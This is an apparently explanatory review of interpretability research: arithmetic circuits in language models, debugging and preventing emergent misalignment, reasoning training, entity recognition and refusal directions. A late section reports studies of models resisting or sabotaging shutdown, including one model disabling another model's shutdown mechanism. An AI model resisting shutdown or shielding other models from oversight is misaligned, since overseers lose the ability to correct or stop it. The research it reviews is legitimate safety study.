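To learn how the circuit works, the team looked at individual neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to preserve most of the performance. The team plotted each one's activation for every pair of input numbers and checked which answers its output vector made more likely. Many of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron was active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to only one of the two numbers, for example when it was even, and often passed this information to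 later layers instead of promoting an answer directly.

The researchers defined several types of rule from observed patterns, including ranges, remainders and digit patterns. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that most activated it overlapped by at least 60% with those the rule should cover. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% followed at least one rule. The team calls the collection a "bag of heuristics" because the model seems to add up the effects of many independent rules.

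### How simple rules can pick out 158

A simplified example shows how this could work for 226 − 68. Suppose the model has only three rules, which promote answers between 150 and 180, answers that end in 8, and answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first corresponds to the neuron just described, and the other two are made up for illustration. Each rule adds one point to every number that satisfies it:

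| Possible answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 128 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Only 158 satisfies all three rules. The only numbers in the range that end in 8 are 158, 168 and 178, and the last two leave remainders of 0 and 1. The model gets the right answer without borrowing from the tens column or using any other step of the method taught in school.

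The method can fail in this example if the range rule does not respond to the prompt, because 158 then ties with 128 and every other number that satisfies the remaining two rules. A real model has many more rules, so losing one of them usually matters less.

### Knocking out the rules

Nikankin and colleagues tested the account by switching off all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on prompts that the heuristic covered fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and it fell less on other prompts. The team says the drop was not larger because some neurons don't respond to prompts that their heuristic should cover, and because the model also uses other heuristics on every prompt.

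In a second experiment, the researchers used the numbers in each prompt to work out which rules should apply, then switched off the neurons for those rules. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules. The experiment comes close to the standard of prediction set out at the start, because the researchers could tell from their account which neurons a particular sum would depend on.

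The account explains mistakes less well. The team compared 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The failed prompts had more relevant neurons on average, contrary to the team's first suspicion that the model lacked enough relevant rules for them. In total, though, those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less than on the prompts the model got right. This is consistent with the account, but we can't use a slight difference between averages to predict which sums a model will get wrong or what it will answer instead.

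The researchers acknowledge that the account also depends on categories that people chose. With enough types of rule to choose from, a 60% match is a fairly lenient standard. All four models treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that splits it into 2, 2 and 6 might more easily learn something closer to the column method.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that models have an algorithm for addition. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% of them right, and the other two got about 80%.

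They began with how GPT-J represents a single number. As the number increased, parts of the activation repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and another part rose roughly in a straight line. They added a period of 100 and described the representation with nine quantities:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 fall at the same point, but the straight-line part gives them different positions. A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so the researchers call the whole structure a generalised helix.

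To check that GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers gave it a sum with one number changed, then restored the activation for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 on average at the most effective layer. Restoring only the nine-part helical approximation raised it by 7.21, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, so the helix does not work merely because it is flexible enough to fit anything.

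A helix allows a model to add by rotation, a method known as the Clock algorithm. Take 36 + 59. On the circle with period 10, 36 is at position 6. Moving on another nine places leads to position 5, the last digit of 95. The same procedure works on the other circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J carries out the addition in stages:

1. The model represents each of the two numbers as a helix at its own token.
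2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum.
4. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for possible answers.

The third stage would make this an algorithm for addition, but it is the least certain. The model could build the new helix with the identity cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but the researchers could not isolate this step. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama, the best of the three models at arithmetic, and the researchers think Llama likely uses modified algorithms. For some other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix captured less of what GPT-J uses than a general-purpose approximation did.

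The helix explains particular mistakes better than the bag of heuristics does. Of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. To test for a problem with carrying, Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether answers that were 10 too low were more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, and found that they weren't.

They traced the errors instead to the final stage, where the scores for possible answers tend to rise and fall with a period of 10. A model might confuse 95 with 85 or 105 because all three numbers are at the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Only the circle with the longest period and the straight line separate them. GPT-J is also slightly biased toward smaller numbers, which would explain why its answers are more often too low.

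This diagnosis is more informative than the one for 9.11 because it explains which wrong answers are common and because the researchers rejected a plausible alternative explanation.

### Two pathways in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel pathways, one that estimates the sum and another that works out its last digit. An estimate in the nineties and a last digit of 5 together give 95.

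The pathways for approximate size and last digit resemble parts of both other accounts. The first is much like a range rule, and the second is much like a rule about endings. On the helix, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit and the circle with period 100 gives a rough position. Neighbouring numbers are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle but only 3.6 degrees apart on the period-100 circle, so the last digit would be easier to read from slightly noisy activations than the exact size.

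### Rival accounts or different levels

The helix and the bag of heuristics mostly describe the same process at different levels. The helix is how a model represents numbers, and the heuristics are what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that follows the rule "ends in 8" could be responding to one point on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons as sums of waves with the helix's four periods, plus linear terms. When they replaced the real inputs with these approximations, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real ones.

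Both teams also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both concluded that the MLPs at the last token do most of the calculation, so the mechanisms they found there are probably related.

The two papers disagree about whether the rules amount to a single algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say that wave-like features are only part of a more complex mechanism, and that many rules contribute independently. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe the neurons work together to rotate a helix, although they accept that this may be one of several methods a model uses. The two views differ most over the unexplained third stage. Addition in GPT-J would be better described as an algorithm if researchers found neurons there carrying out the trigonometric identity, and as a "bag of heuristics" if they found many separate patterns that only approximate it.

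Rules about remainders would also test whether the helix is a complete account. A rule about remainders after division by 3, like the one in the illustration, needs a circle with period 3, which the helix does not have. If neurons that follow such rules turn out to matter for addition, the helix leaves out something important. For now, the evidence suggests that models represent numbers in a fairly orderly way and that a less orderly set of neurons uses this representation, which fits the view that models combine some legible structure with many messy rules.

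Nikankin and colleagues found their circuit using only correct answers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark worked out how GPT-J adds before they turned to its errors. The 9.11 diagnosis did start from an error. It produced a repair and a suggestive list of neurons, but it didn't explain how models compare decimals. The research on whole-number arithmetic doesn't explain this either, because it doesn't cover decimal comparison.

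### Symbols, words and code

Models often solve a problem in one format and fail when it is written in another. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the same heuristic neurons are involved in each format. They gave three Llama 3 models, with one, three and eight billion parameters, the same calculations written as symbols, Python code and word problems.

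Multiplication accuracy varied greatly with the format of the problems. The smallest model solved 21% of them in symbols, 48% in words and 73% in code. The largest solved 75%, 65% and 97% in the same formats.

For each format, the researchers used attribution to shortlist neurons and activation patching to rank them. The lists for the three formats overlapped most when they included only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and less as they grew longer. The more important a neuron is, therefore, the more likely it is to be shared across formats. Removing the shared neurons badly damaged the models' arithmetic, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

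The team then took calculations that a model solved in one format but not in another. They copied the shared neurons' last-token activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from different circuits.

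The transfer result is weaker evidence for this conclusion than the percentages make it seem. These neurons already help promote the answer in the later layers, near the end of the prompt. Copying their activations from a run that reached 158 may therefore insert 158 into the other run. The copying would then succeed whatever had gone wrong earlier, even if the model had failed to extract the right numbers from a word problem.

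Copying activations from a different calculation would help to test whether the neurons carry an answer or repair a process. If the model then gave the answer to that other calculation, the neurons would be carrying an answer. The researchers describe a control of this kind but discuss only the results for random neurons.

The evidence that the formats share neurons is stronger than the evidence that those neurons always have the same function. When the team classified each shared neuron separately in the three formats, only 31% on average received exactly the same labels each time. The figure was 54% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operations. But a neuron can have several labels, and for any two formats, about three quarters of the labels it had in either one appeared in both.

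The experiments also did not alter the attention heads or the earlier layers. Other researchers, whom Naganna and colleagues cite, found that the attention heads that combine the numbers in plain arithmetic are not enough for word problems or code. Plausibly, models extract a calculation from text in different ways but use many of the same neurons to complete it. That would be a general lesson about how models process problems, and it resembles the findings on refusal, where different features of a request seem to contribute to a partly shared decision. It might also explain why the layout of the question affects the 9.11 error, although nobody has tested whether decimal comparison uses these shared neurons.

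### Newer models

The studies of 9.11 and of basic sums used only models from 2024 or earlier, so they cannot show whether models released in 2026 still make the error. The error was probably never universal. Sandoval reports low error rates for the chat versions of Gemma and for Mistral 7B, but that comparison includes impossible percentages.

A correct answer from a newer model would reveal little about its internals. The arithmetic studies required models to answer immediately, in a single token. Many newer models can reason in writing first or use a calculator, and either could hide a faulty first guess. To test whether the confusion persists, researchers would need to make a newer model answer immediately, in several formats, and check whether neurons for verses and dates still push it towards 9.11.

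## Case reports from debugging training and behaviour

Much applied work consists of case reports, in which a team describes one problem, how they looked for its cause and what they found. This is because a developer with a faulty model may have only a few bad outputs and no agreed description of what went wrong, whereas researchers studying arithmetic can generate thousands of sums and check every answer.

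### Which latents led to a misaligned answer

In earlier work on emergent misalignment, OpenAI shortlisted latents ranked by how much their activity changed after fine-tuning. This method could miss latents that mattered, and it required two closely related models, one with the fault and one without.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, made the shortlist with attribution instead, the technique Transluce had applied to the 9.11 error. They started with a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. It still gave acceptable answers some of the time, so they could collect 35 pairs of answers, one misaligned and one acceptable, to the same prompts. For each latent, they estimated how much less likely an answer would be if the latent were at its usual level:

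δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the latent's direction. The vector g measures how sensitive the answer's loss is to the activation, and a lower loss means a more probable answer. Suppose a latent is 4 units above its usual level and each unit lowers the loss by 0.2. Then δ is 0.8, so returning the latent to its usual level should raise the loss by about 0.8. A latent that was 40 units above its usual level but had no effect on the loss would have a δ of zero.

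The researchers then subtracted the score for the acceptable answer from the score for the misaligned one. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the activations on the prompt are identical and only the sensitivities differ:

δ(misaligned) − δ(acceptable) = ((g for acceptable − g for misaligned)·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Latents therefore score high if they were unusually active on the prompt and made the misaligned answer more likely relative to the acceptable one. The estimate assumes that a latent's effect is linear in its activation, so it can be badly wrong where the effect has levelled off.

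Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with the top 100 latents from each ranking. The latents chosen by attribution had a larger average effect, and more of them could make a misaligned model behave better or a well-behaved one behave worse. The words most closely associated with these latents included "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan".

They repeated the exercise on a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs of answers. To their surprise, the same latent ranked first. When they steered well-behaved models with it, misalignment rose by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than with any other latent they tested. The latent was most active on heated political arguments, and steering with it produced inflammatory answers, so they named it "provocative".

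Finding that two such different faults share a cause would be a more general discovery than explaining either one. But a latent that makes any answer more extreme could raise both scores without being the usual cause of either fault, since a grader would mark a violent rant as misaligned and gushing agreement as undesirable validation. A better test would be to remove the latent from both faulty models and measure how much of each fault remains.

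### Training with a concept ablated

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning the wrong lesson from its training data. They considered data that is impractical to clean and has the same unwanted cue in every example. For instance, a model trained on insecure code could learn only to write insecure code or could become malicious in general, and both outcomes fit the examples.

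Their method is called concept ablation fine-tuning. According to *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), it has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record how its activations change.
2. Break the change down into directions, using principal component analysis or a sparse autoencoder, and pick out the ones that appear to represent the unwanted concept.
3. Fine-tune with those directions ablated from the residual stream throughout.

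The third step works because ablation hides the concept from the training process. Suppose a change to the weights added an amount ε of the unwanted direction r̂ to an activation x. After ablation, the result would be the same as before:

(x + εr̂) − (r̂·x + ε)r̂ = x − (r̂·x)r̂

The loss on the answer would not change either, so training creates no pressure to write more of the concept into the activations. The model can still learn whatever else is in the examples.

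*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) quotes the results for a coding model with 32 billion weights, to compare them with those of its own rival method. After ordinary training on insecure code, 4.0% of the model's coherent answers to general questions were misaligned. Ablating directions from principal component analysis reduced this to 0.5%, and ablating sparse-autoencoder latents reduced it to 2.4%. With either kind of ablation, the model still learned most of the narrow task. It wrote insecure code in 84.8% of test cases after the first kind and 87.3% after the second, compared with 93.9% after ordinary training and 39.9% before any fine-tuning.

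In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt tested whether ablating a direction for a misaligned persona during training reduces misalignment more than ablating a random direction, since removing any direction might disrupt training enough to have an effect. Ordinary training gave 4.75% misaligned answers (38 out of 800). Ablating the persona direction reduced this to 1.6%, while ablating a random direction gave 4.4%. The choice of direction therefore seems to matter, although they trained only one model per condition.

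In the same comparison, inoculation eliminated all misaligned answers. Inoculation usually means rewriting the training prompts to ask for the bad behaviour, and it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. It alters the training data, which concept ablation was designed to avoid, but a developer who can edit the prompts may have little use for concept ablation, which is more complicated.

Ablation is also easy to confuse with steering away from a concept, but the two can have opposite effects during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that steering away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, while ablating the direction reduced misalignment in the same model with the same data. Training probably offset the subtraction by writing more of the persona into the weights, and the surplus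 remained when the steering stopped, which is the reverse of preventative steering. The experiment used only one training run per condition on a model with seven billion weights, but it suggests that an intervention may not have the same effect during training as it does afterwards.

Google DeepMind, which supervised the original project, says the researchers tried several unsuccessful ideas before arriving at concept ablation. One was to remove the unwanted concept from the gradients, which training uses to adjust each weight.

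### Finding an unwanted lesson in the weights

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues made a version of the gradient idea work in 2026. Their method, GRASP, does not require anyone to recognise the unwanted concept beforehand. This is useful because emergent misalignment surprised the people who discovered it, and developers are unlikely to have a label ready for the next unexpected behaviour.

The method relies on the unwanted lesson being more consistent across training examples than the task. Writing insecure code involves many separate skills because there are many kinds of security flaw, but the malicious character behind the examples is always the same. If 100 examples each push the weights one unit towards the character and one unit towards one of 25 evenly represented kinds of flaw, the total push is 100 units towards the character and only 4 towards each flaw. The character should therefore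 be the largest single component of the change in the weights.

The researchers first fine-tune the model normally. They then use singular value decomposition, which splits the change in each table of weights into simple pieces and ranks them by size. Each piece reads one direction, v, from its input and writes another, u, to its output, like the rank-1 adapters that were enough to cause emergent misalignment. The researchers discard the fine-tuned model, keep u and v for the largest piece, and train again from the start. This time they remove that piece from every gradient g:

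g' = g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The term ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of uvᵀ the gradient contains. The model can still use the directions u and v as it did before, but training can hardly strengthen the link between them. Concept ablation instead removes the direction altogether, along with anything useful the model was doing with it.

On the insecure-code task, the model trained with GRASP gave no misaligned answers after three passes through the data, and it wrote insecure code in 92.3% of test cases. The researchers also tried the same gradient method with a direction found by comparing activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass to 3.3% after two, apparently because the model learned the persona in other ways. Casademunt and colleagues may have had a similar problem with gradients, although Google DeepMind's account gives no reason why their attempt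 failed.

The team also tested a less artificial fault by fine-tuning a small Qwen model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics, such as healthcare and gun control, rose from 0.336 to 0.473, but only to 0.397 with GRASP.

This result is less useful than it sounds, because fine-tuning made the model worse at giving financial advice. The original model scored 1.69 out of 5 for the substance of its advice, compared with 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP, so a developer would have done better not to fine-tune it. The researchers also knew which fault to measure, because they had created the political slant themselves by selecting posts.

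GRASP only partly explains the fault. The researchers chose datasets where their assumptions were plausible, and with a simpler task the largest piece of the weight change might encode the task itself. Their main comparisons do not include removing a random piece of the same size. Even when the method works, it does not show what the removed directions represent, so someone still has to inspect them and decide whether the model should have learned them.

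*Thinking Leakage* (2026) investigates another possible training fault, in which models that can answer with or without written reasoning let reasoning leak into the mode meant to do without it. It uses a direction in the models' internals associated with this leaked reasoning. Steering the original models along the direction made them more accurate in that mode, and steering the further-trained models against it made them less accurate. This suggests that some of the benefit of further training may come from reintroducing the reasoning. However, steering against the direction also hurt models without this training, by a third to a half as much, and made them repeat themselves more often. Part of the loss in the further-trained models may therefore be a general side effect of steering.

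### What reasoning training adds

Models trained to reason in writing before they answer solve hard problems much better than the base models they come from. The training might teach the model new skills or how to better use the skills it already has.

Google DeepMind says that Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin began by comparing base and reasoning models token by token. The models made similar predictions for most tokens, and the large differences came mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model continued reasonably well. They suspected that the base model was able to backtrack but unable to identify when to do so.

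Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this with a hybrid of the two models. They used a sparse autoencoder with an unusually small dictionary to sort about 430,000 sentences of reasoning into a small number of types, such as checking a result or setting a sub-goal. For each type, they found a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write such sentences. The base model then wrote the answers, while the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add and when. The base model's weights did not change, and they steered only about 12% of its tokens in the best case.

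The October 2025 version of the paper gives these results for MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base score | Hybrid score | Reasoning model's score | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 17.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 58.6% | 75.4% | 86.4% | 60.4% |
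| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The share therefore ranges from almost nothing to almost everything. The 91% comes from the only pair whose reasoning model was trained with reinforcement learning. The other reasoning models were trained to imitate the answers of a much larger model. Imitation may teach a model more that is new, but this is a guess, since only one pair used reinforcement learning. The table also lists two different scores for the same Qwen2.5-32B base model, so differences of about four points may not mean much.

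Controls on the best pair show that timing explains less of the gain than the 91% suggests. Besides the vectors for particular types of sentence, the hybrid used a general vector trained on random samples of reasoning, which seems to capture style, such as fuller and more self-contained explanations. With this vector alone, the hybrid scored 76.8%. Adding the specific vectors at random moments gave 77.8%, and replacing the specific vectors with random ones gave 77.2%. Applying the right vectors at the right moments therefore added about seven points, a third of the 21-point improvement. The general vector's success is still evidence that the base model could already solve many of these problems, but it doesn't support the claim that reasoning training mainly teaches timing.

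The reasoning model also helped determine which tokens were produced, in addition to when to steer. At each steered token, the researchers tried several steering strengths and kept the token to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability, so some of that model's ability may have entered the answers this way.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* computes a direction from the tokens shortly before a reasoning model backtracks. The direction also exists in the base model, but adding it makes only the reasoning model backtrack. The paper infers that the base model already tracks something relevant, perhaps a sign that the argument is going wrong, and that reasoning training teaches the model to act on it. The two results are compatible if learning when to backtrack means connecting an existing signal to an existing skill. That connection would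 be new, so "repurposing" describes the change better than "switching on an ability".

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* gives some support to the idea that the difference is concentrated in a few places. It compared a small base model with a stronger reasoning model token by token, without studying their internals. About 8% of the tokens accounted for most of the gap, and these tended to come early, when the model was choosing an approach. This locates the reasoning model's advantage but does not show that the base model could have made the same choices.

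### Whether a model recognises a name

Language models asked about unfamiliar people or things sometimes invent facts and sometimes respond that they don't know. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) investigates what determines which response they give. According to Google DeepMind, the researchers were using sparse autoencoders to explore hallucination when they came across latents that seemed to indicate whether the model recognised a name.

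For the full study, they asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then scored each latent at the last token of the name:

s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

To find latents that responded to known entities in general, not just to one kind such as basketball players, the researchers ranked each latent by its lowest score across the four entity types. They reversed the score to find latents for unknown entities. The best latents were in the middle layers and could respond to tiny changes in a name. The known-entity latent was active on "Michael Jordan" and the unknown-entity latent on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The same pair also distinguished the film *12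 Angry Men* from the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

The researchers then put 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which refused some of them without any steering. Adding the unknown-entity latent raised refusals to nearly 100%, and it could also make the model decline to answer about a famous player. Editing the weights so that no component could write along this latent's direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity latent reduced them only slightly, but in one example it led the model to make up facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. For comparison, the researchers steered with ten random latents at the same strength. This comparison matters because the added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, and adding a vector that long might change a model's answers whatever its direction. The effects were similar but weaker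 in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Ferrando and colleagues also traced part of the mechanism. Certain attention heads in Gemma move facts from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt, and they attend more to names that are familiar to the model. Adding the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention even to familiar names, so the latent seems to affect whether the model retrieves the facts as well as whether it refuses.

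The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been taught to refuse questions about unfamiliar people. Chat training seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response, much as reasoning training may do for backtracking. This also fits the account of refusal as a partly shared decision.

The latents may track how familiar a name looks rather than how much the model can recall about it. The two usually go together, but many hallucinations probably concern an obscure fact about a famous person, where a familiar name would wrongly indicate that the model can answer. The researchers also found a separate latent that is active on passages about undisclosed or uncertain information. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, this latent would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, which is better than chance but well short of explaining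 hallucination in general.

### Gemini and the shutdown command

Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated another fault without looking inside the model. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, had reported that some models sabotage a mechanism meant to shut them down. This could reflect a drive for self-preservation, which would be a striking discovery about models' goals.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reconstructed the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to request each one, and submit the answers at the end. On its third request, it received a warning that requesting the next problem would shut it down. If it complied, it couldn't submit its answers. The team counted the model as compliant only if its next action was to make the request, so saving its work first counted as a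 failure to comply.

Gemini complied with shutdown in 7% of runs when its instructions did not mention shutdown, and in 84% when it was instructed in advance to allow it. The team read Gemini's written reasoning from the 16% of runs in which it did not comply despite that instruction. In all of these runs, Gemini mentioned finding a way to finish the main task, or at least not losing its progress. In 89% of them, it also considered whether the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

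The team then edited the prompt to state that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else, and compliance rose to 100% across 1,000 runs. It stayed at 100% when they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. Compliance was also 100% when they restored the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied with the same clarified instructions in all 500 runs each.

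The prompt edit told Gemini which instruction mattered more and also told it to keep requesting problems. The team added the second part because Gemini sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing, which their strict measure counted as resistance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from explaining how to comply rather than from setting the priority. The experiment that moved the shutdown to after the task doesn't have this problem.

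Other tests show that clear instructions do not always stop models from resisting shutdown. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports large differences between 13 models across more than 100,000 trials. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where one would expect it to carry more weight. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Palisade's stricter wording reduced resistance in most cases but increased it from 93% to 97% in Grok 4. In Google DeepMind's version of the test, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than DeepMind's own. The DeepMind team takes this as further evidence that behaviour in this test depends too heavily on wording to reveal a preference for survival, though it allows that a mild preference may exist.

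A commenter on the post objected that the explanation misses what made the behaviour worrying. The commenter argued that the model resisted because it reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from reaching its goal, and that the same reasoning applies to almost any goal. An explicit instruction can override the conclusion in one case, on this argument, but developers cannot write an instruction for every case. A reply distinguished this reasoning from a tendency, acquired in training, to seek survival whatever the task, and argued that the experiment provides no evidence of such a tendency. Both sides accept that the model resisted in order to finish its task, but they disagree about how reassuring that is.

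More recent results are harder to attribute to unclear instructions. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when prompts did not stress achieving a goal. But researchers in Berkeley and Santa Cruz say they used no such language when they found models protecting one another. Gemini 3 Flash disabled another model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had previously had good interactions.

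The Gemini 2.5 Pro case is applied interpretability only in the loosest sense, but it provides a baseline for the other cases. Reading the model's reasoning suggested a cause, and editing the prompt produced a prediction that held in two other models. The team did not address how Gemini represents the conflict between its instructions, which would require examining the model's internals.

### Which cases get reported

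A single case can show that a behaviour is possible, and sometimes that a supposed cause is not necessary for it. For example, one model that resists shutdown only when its instructions conflict shows that such resistance doesn't require a drive to survive. But one case cannot show how common a cause is, and neither can a collection of cases if researchers mainly publish their successes.

Google DeepMind's team drops projects that show no early promise. This is sensible for a research group, but it means outsiders rarely hear about the faults that researchers could not explain by studying a model's internals. If a group investigated ten faults and published only the two it explained, readers would not know that the method had failed 80% of the time.

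The five main cases are also not fully independent. Nanda co-wrote the papers on concept ablation, reasoning and hallucination, and his team at Google DeepMind ran the shutdown investigation. Google DeepMind chose all four as examples when it argued for its pragmatic approach. It describes its histories of the first three as "stylised", so they probably leave out some failed attempts.

Baselines can change how we interpret a successful result, as the runs with random vectors and random timing did in the reasoning study. Google DeepMind considers baselines crucial when a project's main contribution is a method, and less important when it is an insight. It values the hallucination study mostly for its method, as evidence that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovery. Ferrando and colleagues compared their latents with random ones, but their main steering test did not include a difference-in-means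 baseline for known and unknown names, which might have found a similar direction more simply.

Developers could make case reports much more informative by choosing which faults to study before anyone knows whether the model's internals will explain them, and then publishing every attempt, including those where someone found the cause first by reading the training data or the model's reasoning.

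## Replication across model families and sizes

A case report usually concerns one model, and its explanation may apply to no other. The obvious check is to repeat the work elsewhere. But researchers who say that a finding "transfers" may mean any of three things:

- The procedure works again. They apply the same recipe to a new model from scratch and get another direction that changes its behaviour.
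- The structure recurs. They find the same internal arrangement in the new model, such as separate signals for harmfulness and refusal.
- The vector carries over. They take a vector from one model, add it to another, and see a similar effect.

Arditi and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 13 models, so their original refusal result shows only that a difference in means is a dependable way to find something that controls refusal. The 13 directions could still represent different things, such as a judgement of harm in one model and a tendency to apologise in another.

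Finding the same structure in several models would teach us more about models in general, provided the test could have come out differently. A method that always returns one vector will find "a single direction" in every model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) points out that applying a vector from one model to another measures what the direction does in the second model, not whether the two models have identical representations, even though a successful transfer may seem like the strongest result.

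All three kinds of evidence are weaker than the number of models suggests, because the models are not independent. Developers train them on overlapping web text, with similar architectures and chat training methods, so agreement among them may partly reflect this shared background rather than something general about language models. Several studies of emergent misalignment also use the same sets of bad advice and nearly the same scoring rules, which may explain some of their agreement.

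### What refusal depends on in four models

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested two explanations of refusal in four open chat models with between 7 and 20 billion weights. A model might refuse a request simply because it registers as harmful, or refusal might draw on the broader moral information that the model uses to judge whether an action is right or wrong.

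The main experiment used OLMo-3, whose developer also releases versions from earlier stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson first found a set of moral directions by contrasting moral with neutral texts. He then took 42 pairs of matched requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. He copied activations from one request of each pair into the other, either in full or only along the first k moral directions, and computed

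R(k) = (effect of copying k moral directions) / (effect of copying everything)

He did this once for the model's internal refusal signal and once for its signal of moral judgement. As k rose from 1 to 3, 8 and 16, R for judgement rose from 0.05 to 0.46, 0.59 and 0.66. R for refusal rose from 0.03 to 0.27 at k = 3, then was between 0.22 and 0.24 at the higher values. Copying a single harm direction gave 0.33. Additional moral information therefore affected the model's judgement but not its refusals, which seem to depend on harm and on other things outside the moral directions.

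The gap between refusal and judgement is less certain than these figures make it look. Reblitz-Richardson's confidence interval for the contrast, −0.07 to 0.39, includes zero. OLMo-3 also refused only about 17% of the most seriously harmful requests in his test, which makes it an odd model for studying refusal.

The other three models gave different results:

| Model | What refusal seems to depend on | Evidence |
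|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Harm | Copying activations, 42 pairs |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Harm | Similarity between directions only |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broad moral information | Copying activations |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | More than harm, but unclear how much more | Copying activations, 19 pairs |

In GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing, the harm direction at the end of the request and the later refusal direction have a cosine similarity of only 0.16. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harm and refusal separately. Another comparison in the same model gave a similarity of 0.977, but it used harm and refusal directions at the same position, computed from overlapping sets of prompts, so they were almost bound to be similar. The similarities during the model's written reasoning are more informative. There, the refusal direction had a similarity of 0.49 with harm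 and 0.13 with the moral information that is unrelated to harm.

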